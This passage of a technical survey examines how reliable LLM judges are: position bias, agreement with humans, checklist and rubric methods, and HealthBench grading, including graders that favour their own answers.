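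Accuracy figures hide the bias because the researchers average the two orders, so a contradictory pair counts as half right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an accuracy of 0.584 on creative writing, but 0.31 of that came from the 62% of pairs on which its verdicts were contradictory. If it called no ties, its verdicts on the other 38% were right (0.584 − 0.31) / 0.38 = 72% of the time. Kimi-K2.6 was consistent on 89% of pairs, but by the same calculation only 57% of those verdicts were right. A more consistent judge is therefore not always better, and an evaluator who discards contradictory verdicts may keep fewer but more accurate ones.

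The bias is much weaker on short texts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, swapped the order of short answers and found that the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of chat questions and 17% of harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% and 38%, compared with 79% on long creative texts. The comparisons also differ in more than length, since two stories can be closer in quality than a right and a wrong answer.

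Newer models still show position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found GPT-5.2, among other models, markedly more robust to order than smaller ones, but the study used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position on Norman and colleagues' chat questions, but it showed a visible preference in *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell an original machine learning study design from a copy with a planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could evidently recognise the flaw even though it chose the flawed design in the other order.

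### Credit for covering the wrong things

LongJudgeBench also contains cases in which a judge gave high marks to a report that mostly did not address the user's question. A chemist asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst in the program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered Gaussian's commands, another program and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. Another user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a technology from Anthropic. The report mostly described a different Anthropic technology for streaming. The judge treated the two as the same and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

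Similarly, the reply to Harwick council got 7 out of 10 despite leaving out winter. An LLM judge can see what the report covers by reading it, but has to keep the question in mind to notice what is missing.

Two chosen cases do not show how common this is. *DeepResearch RewardBench* gives a rough idea by analysing 52 comparisons that at least two of three judges got wrong without a rubric. In 63.5% of them, the judges relied on qualities other than those in the rubric used to produce the label. In another 7.7%, they mistook length, organisation or formatting for depth, and in a further 7.7%, they overlooked missing or invented sources.

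Judges can also be biased toward the style of other models. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the LLM judge rated those reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's 2,490, on a scale like chess ratings. The same judge agreed moderately with the experts on whether a review covered the relevant literature (a correlation of 0.55), and agreed with them less on whether the evidence supported the claims.

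It is less clear whether judges overrate length itself. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdicts on short chat answers. *RubricAtlas* (2026) found that two recent judges gave longer research reports higher scores. If the paper uses natural logarithms, a report twice as long scored about 6 points higher with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4 points higher with GPT-6 Luna. This does not prove bias, because longer reports may be more complete.

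### Results from newer judges

LongJudgeBench didn't test any Claude or Gemini models as judges, or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2, so its results don't cover models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The closest recent test is *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Users submitted a dataset and a task on a website, received a complete analysis from each of two anonymous models, and chose the better one. The reports averaged 13 pages. Three newer LLM judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Only one user voted on each pair, so these rates can't be compared with how often users agree with each other.

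The judges' rankings of the 12 competing models also agreed only moderately with the users' ranking, with correlations from 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of the difference is noise, because each model appeared only about 83 times in the sample. But the judges' and users' preferences also differed in ways that more votes would not average out. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges chose it 57% of the time.

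Judges that disagree with users may still be right. In 37 pairs, all three judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that users chose badly, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. But users who want a quick answer may not check the statistics, so a developer who cares about correctness should compare judges with experts who do.

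One small test with experts had a better result. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five experts judged each pair. The model agreed with 68% of the individual expert judgments, which was higher than the experts' rate of agreement with one another, and it agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Because there were so few pairs, the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is wide, from 54% to 80%.

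### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Testing a judge against other LLMs is cheaper than collecting human labels. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) measured how much LLM judges agree. In the study, 32 models wrote responses to 100 writing tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored each response at 11 temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's output, for a total of 105,600 judgments.

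The three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On single responses from the same model, their scores had a correlation of only 0.72. Ranking the models was easier because each model's score was averaged over 100 responses and the models differed widely in quality. Their mean scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, and eight had not been trained to follow instructions. A developer choosing between two good models faces a harder comparison.

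Even a correlation of 0.72 overstates how closely the scores match. A judge that gives three texts 6, 7 and 8 correlates perfectly with one that gives them 8, 9 and 10, although every score differs by two points. The intraclass correlation, which penalises such differences, was 0.67. It fell to 0.38 for texts by DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model. Song and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on good writing to judges relying on surface features. A simpler explanation for some of the drop may be that DeepSeek-R1's texts are all similar in quality, so small differences between judges affect the correlation more.

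Some of the agreement between judges also comes from the shared rubric rather than from the text. When each judge wrote its own rubric after setting out what it knew about the subject, the correlation between judges was 0.22 on one model's responses and 0.25 on another's. When the judges had to use the same five headings but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Some increase is natural, because judges with different rubrics measure different things.

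LLM judges can all make the same mistake, as they did with an investor pitch for an education start-up in China after 2021. The pitch projected rapid growth from tutoring schoolchildren, although China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. With the standard rubric, the judges all missed the ban and gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10. After being prompted to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Agreement fell because two of the judges had found a real flaw. Song and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't say whether this method makes scores more accurate in general.

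A simple model explains how judges can agree with each other more than with people. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the text's quality, an error that all judges share, and an error of its own. A person's score contains only quality and a personal error of the same size. The expected correlations are:

- two judges: 2/3 = 0.67
- two people: 1/2 = 0.50
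- a judge and a person: 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41

Averaging many judges removes their individual errors but not the error they share, so the average's correlation with true quality cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. A preference for polished formatting would be one such shared error.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured all three correlations, using five LLM judges and three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

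| Criterion | Judge and judge | Person and person | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the LLM judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Most of this gap disappeared on the third criterion, which has verifiable answers. Averaging more judges moved the result toward the judges' shared view rather than the human one.

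Comparing LLM judges with human annotators can be misleading when the annotators disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another on how comprehensive a legal analysis was (alpha 0.41) but correlated only weakly with the average of three human annotators. The annotators barely agreed with one another (alpha 0.09), so their average is a poor standard for any judge.

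Errors in the same direction are stronger evidence. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. Compared with the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and the other three judges also tended to be too lenient. Part of this gap reflects the clinician's high standards, since the two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.47). But using more judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians', which is what we would expect if the judges shared the same error.

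## Checklists for general writing quality

Adding judges does not remove an error they share. An evaluator can instead ask one judge more questions, using a checklist in place of a vague quality such as coherence.

"Rate this report's coherence from 1 to 5" combines several questions, including whether the paragraphs follow from one another and whether the report repeats itself. Two LLM judges, like two human raters, may weigh these differently or use the scale differently. A question such as "Does each paragraph add something new?" leaves less to interpret, and the writer can see from a "no" what to fix. *AutoChecklist* (2026) notes that yes-or-no answers about a single text also avoid the position bias of pairwise comparisons.

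### How much error averaging removes

A checklist score is usually an average, and averaging cancels random errors. Suppose a checklist has K items, the judge's error on each has variance s², and the errors on any two items have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors has K variance terms of s² and K(K−1) covariance terms of rs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

Var = s² [1/K + r(K−1)/K]

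For K = 20 and r = 0.3, the variance is s²(0.05 + 0.285) = 0.335s², compared with 0.05s² if the errors were independent. Twenty items with correlated errors are therefore only about as good as three with independent errors. As K grows, the variance approaches rs², and adding more items cannot reduce it below that.

| Items | Standard deviation of the error, r = 0 | Standard deviation of the error, r = 0.3 |
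|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 5 | 0.45s | 0.66s |
| 20 | 0.22s | 0.58s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.55s |

In the earlier example of raters marking 20 units, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the standard deviation from 6.7 points to 17. Some correlation is likely, because the same model answers every item and a fluent style can make it lenient on all of them.

The formula also shows that a checklist with 20 items and r = 0.3 has less random error than a single score if the typical error on an item is less than 1.7 times the error of the single score, measured on the same scale. Asking one model for the single score several times and averaging the results reduces the error only slightly, because repeated answers from one model tend to share their errors, so r is close to 1.

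Averaging can't fix a badly chosen checklist either, such as one that omits something important, counts one thing several times or gives its items the wrong weights. The reply to Harwick council passed three of the five items, for a score of 0.60. Suppose the evaluator adds three items to check whether the reply states the price of an electric bus, the price of a diesel bus and the yearly saving. The same reply passes all three, and its score rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Four of the eight items now test the cost comparison, which gives it an effective weight of 4, while anything missing from the list has a weight of zero.

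### CheckEval: many questions with equal weights

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, built checklists for two collections of short texts. SummEval contains news summaries that experts rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains replies in conversations, with human ratings for qualities such as naturalness. The method has four steps:

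1. People divide each quality into parts. Fluency, for example, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. When LLMs did this step, they often confused one quality with another.
2. People write three to five seed questions for each quality, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly.
3. GPT-4o adds related questions and more detailed ones, such as whether the names of people and places are spelled correctly. It then removes questions that duplicate others, belong to a different quality or could get a "yes" for bad writing. This leaves 20 to 35 questions per quality.
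4. The judge answers the questions in groups, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the judge gives each quality a single number. Across 12 judge models, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.48 to 0.55 on the conversations. The gain varied greatly between models, as these results for the summaries show.

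| Judge | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The judges that did best with G-Eval gained little from checklists. GPT-4o gained a lot, but with G-Eval it had done worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the G-Eval prompt probably suited it badly. A better prompt for a single score might have produced some of the same gain. Sampling G-Eval three times and averaging the scores did not help; the correlation for Mistral-Large on the conversations stayed at 0.64.

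Most of CheckEval's benefit comes from the first few questions. GPT-4o's additions increased the number of questions from about four to about 28, but raised the average correlation on the summaries only from 0.46 to 0.48. A gain this small is expected if the errors on different questions are correlated.

CheckEval's larger reported benefit is higher agreement between judges. On the summaries, alpha rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval. Part of this rise comes from replacing a five-point scale with two options, so Lee and colleagues also converted G-Eval's scores to pass or fail, and a large gap remained. But some of the alphas look wrong. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost equal for two-way labels with no missing ratings, but the paper reports an alpha of 0.01 and a kappa of 0.57 for the largest models' converted scores on the conversations. Measured by kappa, agreement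 improves less between G-Eval's original scores and CheckEval, rising from 0.19 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on the conversations.

Three people filled in the checklist by hand for 20 summaries to test whether it measures what the experts had rated. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the original expert ratings. Scores from three large LLMs correlated at 0.72 to 0.73 with the people's checklist scores. The sample is tiny, but even human answers to the checklist did not fully reproduce the overall ratings. One reason may be that the experts did not follow SummEval's definitions. It defines fluency by formatting and grammar, but Lee and colleagues found that the experts often rated general readability instead.

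Scoring the 1,600 summaries on the full checklist cost about $22 with GPT-4o (1.4 cents per summary) and $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini (0.08 cents per summary).

### HelloEval: a few questions with fitted weights

CheckEval gives every question the same weight. Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelloBench* that this distorts the overall score, because some qualities matter more than others. Their benchmark has 647 tasks that call for long texts, including essays, stories, screenplays and answers to open questions. Its scoring method, HelloEval, has two stages.

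In the preparation stage, the researchers write four to six yes-or-no questions for each type of task. Five annotators answer these questions for texts by four language models and also give each text an overall score. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the overall score y from the answers x, where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the second stage, GPT-4o answers all the questions about a new text in one call, and a program adds up the weights of the questions the text passes. If the weights for Harwick's five items were 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the reply would score 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 10. The missing answer about winter would lose it 3 points, the most of any item.

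Que and colleagues report that HelloEval correlated better with human evaluation than ROUGE, BLEU and several other LLM-judge methods did. The comparison is valuable because the texts are long for this kind of research, typically around 2,000 words for the better models. There are two reasons for caution. The annotators based their overall scores on their own checklist answers, so the weights may describe how they combined those answers rather than how a reader would judge the text without a checklist. HelloEval is also fitted to human scores, which an ordinary LLM judge is not.

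That second advantage could explain much of the gain. The regression learns from human scores which qualities the annotators value and how they use the scale. A fair comparison would give a single-score judge the same human data, perhaps as examples in its prompt or to correct its scores afterwards. In September 2026, Marcheggiani and colleagues found that splitting the evaluation brought no gain over a fair baseline that didn't split it, and they traced earlier gains to training on human labels.

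Fitted weights don't always help. Lee and colleagues used a fifth of the SummEval ratings to fit a weight for each CheckEval question, and the correlation rose for two of the 12 judges and fell for the other ten. CheckEval has 20 to 35 overlapping questions per quality, so there are many weights to estimate from limited data, and equal weights may already be close to the best ones. HelloEval's four to six questions cover more distinct qualities, so fitting their weights is easier and probably matters more.

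### Checklists against a single judgment

A checklist can also help a judge that still gives the final verdict. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* with eight judge models and six ways of having GPT-4o write a checklist for each task. Each judge answered the checklist items, then either chose between two responses or scored one response from 1 to 5. The baseline without a checklist was reasonably strong because the judge explained its reasoning before giving a verdict.

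The researchers also tried using checklists selectively. The judge first evaluated each case ten times without a checklist, and used one only if those verdicts were inconsistent. If seven verdicts favoured one response and three the other, for example, the inconsistency was 3. The researchers tested thresholds from 1 to 5.

On 885 pairs, using checklists selectively significantly improved accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. On 250 single responses, none of the 48 combinations improved significantly. Checklists may still help with single scores, because this sample was smaller and the human scores were less reliable. The experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, whereas human agreement on the pairs was above 90%.

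No way of writing the checklist was best for every judge. Asking for items that mention the expected content, such as the height of Mount Everest, worked well for GPT-4o, while some smaller judges did better with other methods. An evaluator therefore has to test a checklist with the judge that will use it. Ten trial verdicts per case also take a lot of computation. A rule that needs only two, which Furuhashi and colleagues did not test, would be to compare each pair in both orders and use the checklist only when the verdicts conflict.

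Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that a single judgment did better. Working at RAND, a policy research organisation, they compared five ways of using LLMs to give a text a score:

- a single prompt containing the whole rubric;
- a list of items to check;
- decomposition into separate criteria;
- metaprompting, in which an LLM refines the rubric;
- automatic prompt optimisation with a program called DSPy.

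They tested these methods with five LLMs on student essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to make a model produce harmful content. They measured normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the expert's score as a share of the scale. The single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Decomposition did consistently worse than the simpler approaches. The list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models or tasks with long lists of criteria.

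An LLM judge using the single rubric sometimes matched or beat people without expertise in the subject, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, so it does not show that LLMs can generally replace such graders, and it provides no evidence about replacing experts. More relevant to checklists, a judge can read a detailed rubric and still do best by giving one score.

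Splitting an evaluation can also require many more LLM calls without improving accuracy. In *SESSE* (2026), a program looks for patterns in a judge's past mistakes, turns them into questions about which of two responses is better in some respect, and combines the answers. With capable judges, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a single overall verdict with step-by-step reasoning, and one configuration needed about 282 LLM calls per example. The individual answers helped diagnose errors, including faulty benchmark items, but a developer who only needs to know which response is better has little reason to make the extra calls.

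*DnA-Eval* (2025), which also splits an evaluation and combines the parts, reports improvements of up to 39.6%. That is the best result across several models and benchmarks, so it is not a guide to the typical gain.

### Which changes to a rubric help

The wording of the criteria can matter as much as their number. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested changes to rubrics for student essays and responses to instructions, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges. The judges generally agreed more with people when the rubric included representative examples and more context, and when the researchers scored each criterion in a separate call to reduce order effects. More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement.

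In one essay task, the effect of adding context and three scored examples to separate calls depended on the judge. With GPT-4o, Kendall's tau rose from 0.474 to 0.552 for ideas and from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice. With Llama, agreement stayed at 0.552 for ideas and fell from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice. Separate calls alone had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's tau for organisation was 0.448 with all the criteria in one call and 0.497 with separate calls, but its tau for spelling and grammar was slightly lower with separate calls. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in their own pilot, so an evaluator should check that separate calls help before paying for them.

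Huynh and colleagues also found that a cautious way of combining criteria can lower agreement. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Under this rule, an essay with marks of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 does not beat one with five 3s, although most readers would probably prefer the first. The rule removes the need to choose weights, but it leaves many pairs without a winner.

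Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the more targeted change of rewriting only the criteria that judges disagree about. Disagreement may mean that a criterion's wording is ambiguous, so clarifying it might make the whole rubric more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 split the scoring guidelines for several datasets into smaller criteria, and five judges from three companies applied these to a set of development texts. Claude then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement, without using human ratings. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria, chosen at random.

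On the SummEval news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Alpha was 0.572 in the control, so the gain came from choosing the disputed criteria rather than from rewriting alone. Agreement with the experts did not change detectably (Kendall's tau differed by −0.007, with an uncertainty range from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and Topical-Chat replies, neither kind of agreement changed detectably.

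For example, judges using the Harwick checklist might disagree about whether "order 40 electric buses now" names a next step for the council. An editor could end the disagreement by rewriting the item to require a date and a responsible official. Every judge would then fail the reply, even though the council might have been satisfied with the original sentence. The disagreement shows that the item is ambiguous, but only the people whose standard it represents can say which reading is right. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide.

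Their experiment also tested the effect of structure alone. Before rewriting anything, they presented the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria, with the judge still giving one overall score. On the summaries, agreement among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. Tau with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.480, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On the other two datasets, agreement with people was the same to three decimal places. Turning a paragraph of instructions into a list is therefore not enough to improve a judge.

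A more basic problem is that LLM judges can get negatively worded criteria backwards. One medical criterion in the study passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. When Han and Kim tried it on an invented response made up entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed the response. Haiku's explanation correctly described the failure, but its final answer was "true". *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that, on Korean customer-support conversations, the odds that judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for criteria with negations, conditions or exceptions as for plain positive ones. Evaluators can avoid some of these errors by wording every item so that "yes" means good, as CheckEval does.

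### Why the results differ

Most of these findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. CheckEval's gains were largest for judges that did badly with G-Eval, while Dev and colleagues compared decomposition against a single prompt containing a detailed rubric. A checklist can improve on a vague request for a score without improving on a well-written rubric.

The studies also measure success differently. Suppose experts give three texts 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and a checklist gives them 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8. The checklist ranks the texts correctly, but its scores are off by an average of 0.53 points. A judge that gives 2, 4 and 4 is off by an average of only 0.33, although it can't separate the last two texts. The checklist does better on correlation, which Lee and colleagues measured, but worse on absolute error, which RAND measured. A developer ranking systems can accept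 the checklist's compressed scale, but a teacher assigning grades would have to correct it first.

The disagreement is over whether splitting the evaluation adds accuracy when a judge giving a single judgment has equally clear instructions and the same access to human labels. The evidence here favours the single judgment for scoring one text. For choosing between two texts, Furuhashi and colleagues' results suggest that a checklist can help when the judge is inconsistent. Only Han and Kim's comparison used the strongest judges of late 2026, and it tested wording and presentation rather than separate scores for each criterion.

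Most of the texts were also short. A SummEval summary is a few sentences long, a Topical-Chat reply is often a single sentence, and student essays usually run to a few hundred words. HelloBench texts are closer to the length of a report, but still much shorter than those in LongJudgeBench, where rubrics helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

Yes-or-no items work less well on long texts. Lee and colleagues point out that a long text may be clear in its first half and confused in its second, which a single answer can't express. Strict items also become harder to pass as a text grows. If each page independently has a 5% chance of containing a spelling mistake, a one-page text passes "Are all words spelled correctly?" 95% of the time, but a 20-page text written with equal care passes only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

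For qualities that can vary between sections, the evaluator can apply each item to every section and report the share of sections that pass. Suppose a 9,000-token report has ten equal sections, and each call adds 1,000 tokens of instructions and 200 tokens of answers. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, checking the sections separately costs about $0.12, compared with $0.04 for checking the whole report in one call. Items about the whole report, such as whether it contradicts itself or answers the question, still need a judge that reads all of it.

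## Expert-written criteria in medicine and law

Most of the checklists described so far cover qualities that any text can have, such as clarity. A medical or legal answer must also contain particular facts, which differ by question, and listing them usually takes an expert. With such a list, an LLM judge needs less medical or legal knowledge, but an answer may lose no points for an error the expert didn't foresee.

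### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical answers, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An AI model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader checks it against that conversation's criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

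Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward things a good answer should do, and negative points penalise faults. The grader, GPT-4.1, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it, without seeing the points. The score is then:

score = sum of points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reprint the criteria for one question. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Suppose an answer does the following:

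| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Says staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise | 10 | Yes |
| Advises working with staff to get immediate transport | 10 | Yes |
| Takes the limited local resources into account | 8 | Yes |
| Names serious warning signs | 9 | Yes |
| Says that time is critical | 9 | Yes |
| Four criteria on common complications and how to handle them | 29 | No |
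| Recommends manoeuvres that a person in labour can't do herself | −10 | Yes |
| Four other faults, such as failing to advise a transfer | −40 | No |

The positive points add up to 75, so the score is (46 − 10) / 75 = 0.48. If the answer had left out the impractical manoeuvres, it would have scored 0.61. A shorter, safe answer that met only the first three criteria would score 28/75, or 0.37, so good content can outweigh bad advice. An evaluator who considers some errors unacceptable should report them separately instead of relying on the total.

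The weights are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025), which generates criteria from clinical guidelines instead, argues that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another. In the example, an answer that never mentions a transfer misses the 20 points for recommending one and also loses 10 points for the omission.

### Testing the grader against physicians

HealthBench's developers had physicians label whether an answer met a given criterion, for 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 labels by 186 physicians. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians compared with one another scored from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

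The physicians' agreement with each other is a low bar. They marked 77% of cases as met and disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement between physicians caps the score a grader can reach. The cap can be estimated by assuming that exactly two physicians labelled each case, as is true for 94% of cases, and that each label counts separately. One physician scored against the other would then get a macro-F1 of 0.68. A grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would get 0.80 if it called every split case "met" and 0.86 if it called every one "not met". GPT-4.1's 0.709 is therefore at the human level but well below the cap, so disagreement can't explain all of its errors.

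A larger gap is that the labels cover only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. They provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of other criteria, each of which applies to only one conversation. Those may be easier to grade because they often name a specific fact, but HealthBench's test doesn't show this.

The result also doesn't carry over to other graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published. Gemma's grades were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the subset with only shared criteria. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, and subtracting a constant can't correct the difference because its direction changes.

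LLM judges' tendency to favour their own answers also affects rubric scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared 12 graders with the majority verdict of five models, adjusting for each grader's general strictness. GPT-5 overrated its own HealthBench answers by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by nearly 11. Some graders showed no such bias. Criteria that deduct points were more prone to the bias than criteria that award them.

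*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when the grader had both criteria and an official answer. The answer may leave less room for bias. Clear criteria alone don't prevent it, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on coding tasks whose criteria a program can check. Using a grader from a different company than the model under test is a simple precaution.

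### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in the labels to differences in how strict physicians are in general, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. That 81.8% includes disagreement, but also real differences between answers, since one answer may meet a criterion that another doesn't.

In an analysis of disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 4% to 7% of it, so rewriting the disputed criteria, as Han and Kim did, would probably remove little of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

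Missing information made a clearer difference. Separate groups of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence itself was unsettled, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

For example, if a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may accept general advice while another wants the model to ask for the age first. Adding the age to the question would end that disagreement, but the test would no longer show whether a model asks for it. The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician labelled the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from lasting differences of opinion rather than slips.

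### HealthBench Professional and errors that rubrics miss

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests the answers that models give clinicians. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that its score adjusts for answer length. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This means that the model's answers met more of the listed criteria, but not necessarily that they contained fewer errors.

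Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much that distinction matters. They had one LLM answer the questions and another plant a single medical error in each answer, without seeing the criteria. Clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. These are the results for 500 HealthBench questions:

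| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 types | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| Urgent case treated as not urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 6% |
| Missing step | 34% | 56% | 11% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% |

If grading noise is equally likely to favour either version, it also accounts for about 11 of the 31 percentage points in the first row, so the rubric detected the error in only about a fifth of the pairs. On HealthBench Professional, 89% of pairs got the same score, probably because the benchmark has so few criteria per answer.

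Rubrics worked best on errors that an expert can anticipate. A physician writing criteria for an answer about chest pain will probably require it to recommend urgent care, but can't list every wrong dose it might contain. Checking the answer's claims against outside sources can find such errors.

Some expert-written criteria may be wrong. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an LLM to compare the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. An answer that follows the guidelines could lose points on those 28.

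The way physicians combine requirements also affects scores. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split every criterion that asks for "at least one of the following" into separate items. If such a criterion has four options and is worth 8 points, an answer with one option gets 8 points before the split and 2 after it. The split lowered the scores of six models by 2.4 to 4.5 points. Splitting criteria that ask for "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit. With both kinds split, the ranking of the models stayed the same, so a developer could ignore this problem when choosing between models, but not when requiring a minimum score. Whether the original or the split version is more accurate depends on what the physician meant.

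### General and specific criteria

HealthBench criteria vary in how specific they are, and Dhole and Agichtein tested whether this matters. They gave LLM judges from Alibaba's Qwen family a good and a bad answer to each question and checked which one got the higher score. The judges worked in four conditions:

- no rubric, only a request for a single score;
- five general criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following;
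- 37 criteria that many questions share;
- the physicians' criteria for that particular question.

Judges picked the good answer most often when they used question-specific criteria. They also did better with shared criteria than with no rubric, but they often decided that both answers met the shared criteria, which produced many ties.

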